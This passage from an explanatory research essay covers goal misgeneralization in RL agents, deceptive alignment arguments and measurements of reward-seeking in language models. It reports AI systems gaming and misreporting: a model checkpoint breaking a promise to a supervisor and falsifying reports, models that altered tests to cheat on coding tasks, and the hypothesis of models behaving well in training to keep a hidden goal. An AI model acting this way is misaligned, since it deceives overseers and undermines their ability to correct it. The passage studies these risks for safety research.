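| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Move right | Coin no longer always at the right end |
| Maze, version 1 | Reach the cheese | Go to the upper right corner | Cheese no longer always in the corner |
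| Maze, version 2 | Reach a yellow line | Go to the yellow object | Yellow gem and red line instead of yellow line |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many |

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. In the second version of the maze, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time.

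Identifying the proxy takes further tests. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. When the researchers let it pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. But the critic, which predicts future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part of the agent that chooses actions.

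### When the proxy sometimes fails

In the terms used so far, the proxy is the cue, the intended goal is the core feature, and λ is the share of training situations in which both recommend the same action. In ordinary CoinRun training, λ is 1, so, as with the digits stacked on vehicles, nothing in the training data favors the core feature over the cue. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback.

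They also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and a larger share reduced it further. If the Boolean calculation carried over, a fully learned proxy with λ = 0.98 would leave only 8% of the gradient for the intended goal, and learning would take about 13 times as long. The result doesn't rule out such a delay, because training may have been long enough for the agents to learn the intended goal anyway. For example, an agent that trains for 200 million steps, as one did in *CoinRun* (2023), would spend about 4 million of them in that 2% of levels.

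If 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, an agent following the proxy loses reward in only some of them. A *CoinRun* agent trained only with coins at the right end still got the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels with random positions, though it may have picked up many of them in passing. It beat the paper's baseline by 3.63%, which may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent misses 41% of the randomly placed coins, it loses reward in only 0.8% of all levels. λ is higher still when counted by action, because moving right is usually correct until the agent reaches the coin. The value of λ for an agent therefore depends on whether one counts actions, levels or lost rewards, an ambiguity that the Boolean tasks don't have.

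The kind of exception matters as well as the number. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level. But in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

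The mazes may differ from CoinRun because they allow a mixed rule, in which an agent heads for the corner and looks for the cheese once it gets close. An agent following this rule would earn nearly full reward in training, so longer training would do little to change its behavior, but it would fail when the cheese was far from the corner. In CoinRun, an agent that runs straight to the wall can miss a coin that is only slightly in front of the wall.

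An easy feature can speed up learning of the intended task and still leave the agent with the wrong goal. Keys and Chests resembles the staircase functions because collecting keys is part of opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and learning to collect keys should have made it easier to learn to open chests. But when keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

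### Choosing levels that separate the proxy from the goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way to make better use of rare exceptions. An agent's regret in a level is the highest possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. Following the proxy causes no regret in levels where the proxy leads to the goal, but it can cause high regret in levels where it doesn't. An automatic adversary that selects levels with high regret should therefore select more levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal.

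Most of the regret-based methods chose distinguishing levels more often than their share of the available levels, and they prevented goal misgeneralization in some cases where distinguishing levels were too rare for random sampling to prevent it. In a maze game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods trained agents to pursue the intended goal when only 1% of the available levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer.

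Selecting levels by regret is like giving minority examples more weight, but it has an advantage over methods such as Just Train Twice, which use raw mistakes. An agent fails on an impossible level but has zero regret, so a perfect measure of regret would not select that level. But the methods have to estimate the best possible reward, and in Keys and Chests, one way of estimating it selected distinguishing levels no more often than random sampling did.

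### How an agent's errors differ from a classifier's

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which compares the reward an agent gets with the reward a critic predicted. Once the agent reliably reaches the coin by moving right, the critic can predict the reward, so ordinary levels provide little learning signal. If the agent then misses a coin in an unusual place, it gets much less reward than the critic predicted. As in the Boolean tasks, the signal is small on majority examples and large on minority examples.

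A reward contains less information than a label, however. In a task with two labels, a mistake reveals the correct answer. An agent that misses the coin learns that its actions turned out worse than expected, but not which actions would have been better. To learn that, it first has to reach a coin in an unusual place by chance. CoinRun makes this easy, because an agent that moves right passes many of the coins anyway. In a task where the proxy leads the agent away from the intended goal, it might never reach the goal, in which case even many exceptions would teach it little.

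The agent's actions also affect its training data, so λ can change during training. Reaching the coin ends an episode, so an agent that misses it should stay in that level longer, which gives the exceptions more than their original share of the data. In other environments, an agent might avoid the places where its proxy fails, which would make the exceptions rarer. Qiu and colleagues could hold λ fixed because a network's predictions didn't affect the next string.

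### Could an early proxy protect itself?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how a wrong goal might survive even when the training data include cases where it conflicts with the intended goal. Early in training, a model doesn't yet understand the intended goal, so it adopts a proxy. Later, it comes to understand the intended goal and that training will change the model if it makes mistakes. If it cares about what happens after training, it has a reason to behave as intended during training. This behaviour, called deceptive alignment, would remove the errors that training could have used to correct the proxy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a related argument about today's training methods in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

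The Boolean results support the first steps of this argument, that networks learn a reliable, easy cue first and that the cue then delays learning of the core feature. They also give some support to the idea that early learning has lasting effects, because a reliable cue usually stays encoded in the hidden layers. But they don't support the idea that a proxy keeps controlling behavior simply because it was learned first, since networks trained on fresh examples eventually base their predictions on the core feature. A proxy could survive the same training pressure only if the agent got the exceptions right in order to keep the proxy. The Boolean networks can't test this step because they have no goals or knowledge of training.

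Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that a model is unlikely to acquire long-term goals before it understands the intended goal, or at about the same time, which is the dangerous case. Pretraining on text should teach a model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically before further training gives it goals of its own. Pointing the model at the intended goal would then be easier than creating a separate proxy. Even if the model did adopt a proxy first, it would probably understand the intended goal before its aims extended beyond the current episode. Until they did, it would have no reason to hide the proxy, and every case where the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior would help to correct it.

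The CoinRun results give some support to the claim that training on exceptions to a proxy corrects an agent's reliance on it. The language experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model that has the right concept will also act on it. Ahuja and colleagues examined a model that could compute the syntactic rule long before it used the rule for predictions. But the RoBERTa model with the most pretraining often preferred the linguistic feature without training on any exceptions, which is consistent with Wheaton's argument.

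Wheaton also argues that gradient descent would not produce deceptive alignment by accident, because long-term goals and knowledge of being in training help a model deceive only in combination. A small increase in one without the other brings no benefit. Each bit in a two-bit parity is also uninformative without the other, yet networks can learn the parity. The argument therefore better supports the view that deceptive alignment would be learned slowly than the view that it would not be learned at all.

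The barrier would also be lower if one of the properties were useful for another reason, just as adding x₁ to the target makes x₁x₂ easier to learn. Wheaton expects developers to train models for long-term goals deliberately, but only after starting with shorter-term ones, which would leave time to correct a proxy. The Boolean tasks contain nothing like an episode or a long-term goal, so they can't be used to estimate how long that period would last.

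### Siding with the grader

Wheaton explicitly sets aside models that aim directly at reward, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training, and a reward-seeking model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

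To separate the two, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

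The preferences had to conflict because, in earlier tests with documents about only one side, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise this as a test.

The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

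The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints on average sided more with the grader against each of the others. Preferences between the other three changed less, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

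A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is the difference in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p.

| Checkpoint | Told that grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse | Difference in log-odds |
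| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The result was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

This order is the reverse of the one in the argument about early proxies. If the grader is flawed, the intended behaviour earns reward most of the time, but doing whatever the grader rewards earns it every time, provided the model predicts the grader correctly. During training, the intended goal is then the less reliable feature, and following the grader is the core feature. The unwanted strategy can arrive late because it is harder to learn, and further training favours it. More varied examples may not help, since a model that correctly predicts the grader also earns reward on those.

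If the Boolean account applied here, a grader that rarely disagreed with the developers' intentions would make the model slower to start following the grader. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary how often the grader was wrong during the o3 run, so the upward trend shows the order of learning but not a delay. They also compared two other models with versions that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. For one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This fits the idea that frequent disagreement between reward and intention strengthens reward-seeking, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from other effects of the training.

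The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo may have no such tendency, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

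### How traits spread during training

A trait can become more common during reinforcement learning even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose that each possible response either has a trait or doesn't, and that an update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor. The trait's share of responses, T, then changes by

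T(1 − T) × (average factor with the trait − average factor without it).

If the factors differ by 0.1, a trait present in half of all responses gains 2.5 percentage points, one present in 2% gains 0.2, and one that never appears gains nothing.

The paper illustrates this with a simple policy that stores a separate probability for each response. Reward depended on the quality of a response, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The researchers varied how strong this correlation was and how common the trait was at the start. The Price equation closely tracked the trait's rise and fall.

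The trait here is a spurious cue, but the intended strategy also has to appear before training can select it. Suppose a policy chooses between always following the proxy and always following the intended goal. The proxy earns reward in a share λ of situations and the intended goal earns it in all of them, so the intended strategy's advantage is 1 − λ. Under a simple policy gradient, the time the intended strategy takes to grow from a given starting probability is inversely proportional to this advantage, so growth takes five times as long at λ = 0.98 as at λ = 0.9. The Boolean delay depends on the minority's share in a similar way, but in this example both strategies exist from the start and the network doesn't have to discover any features.

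This kind of model leaves out how neural networks generalise. A network's responses share weights, so rewarding one response can also make another more likely, even one it has never produced.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks changes in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause them, so that researchers can measure them instead of relying on verbal arguments. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

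*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to win. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities.

A calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each with its own heuristic, and reward-seeking works in all of them. Under a simple policy gradient, a rare strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to its square, so the time until the strategy becomes common is inversely proportional to its starting share. Reward-seeking is reinforced throughout training, and each heuristic in 1/N of it. If each heuristic starts at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.01%, reward-seeking becomes common first when there are more than 100 kinds of task. If reward-seeking starts at 0.001%, that threshold rises to 1,000.

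With fewer kinds of task, the agent learns the heuristics first. Once they earn nearly all the available reward, training does little to strengthen reward-seeking, as in gradient starvation. Varied training can therefore have opposite effects on different proxies. It helped the CoinRun agent learn to pursue the coin, but in these models it also stops the easy heuristics from being learned before reward-seeking.
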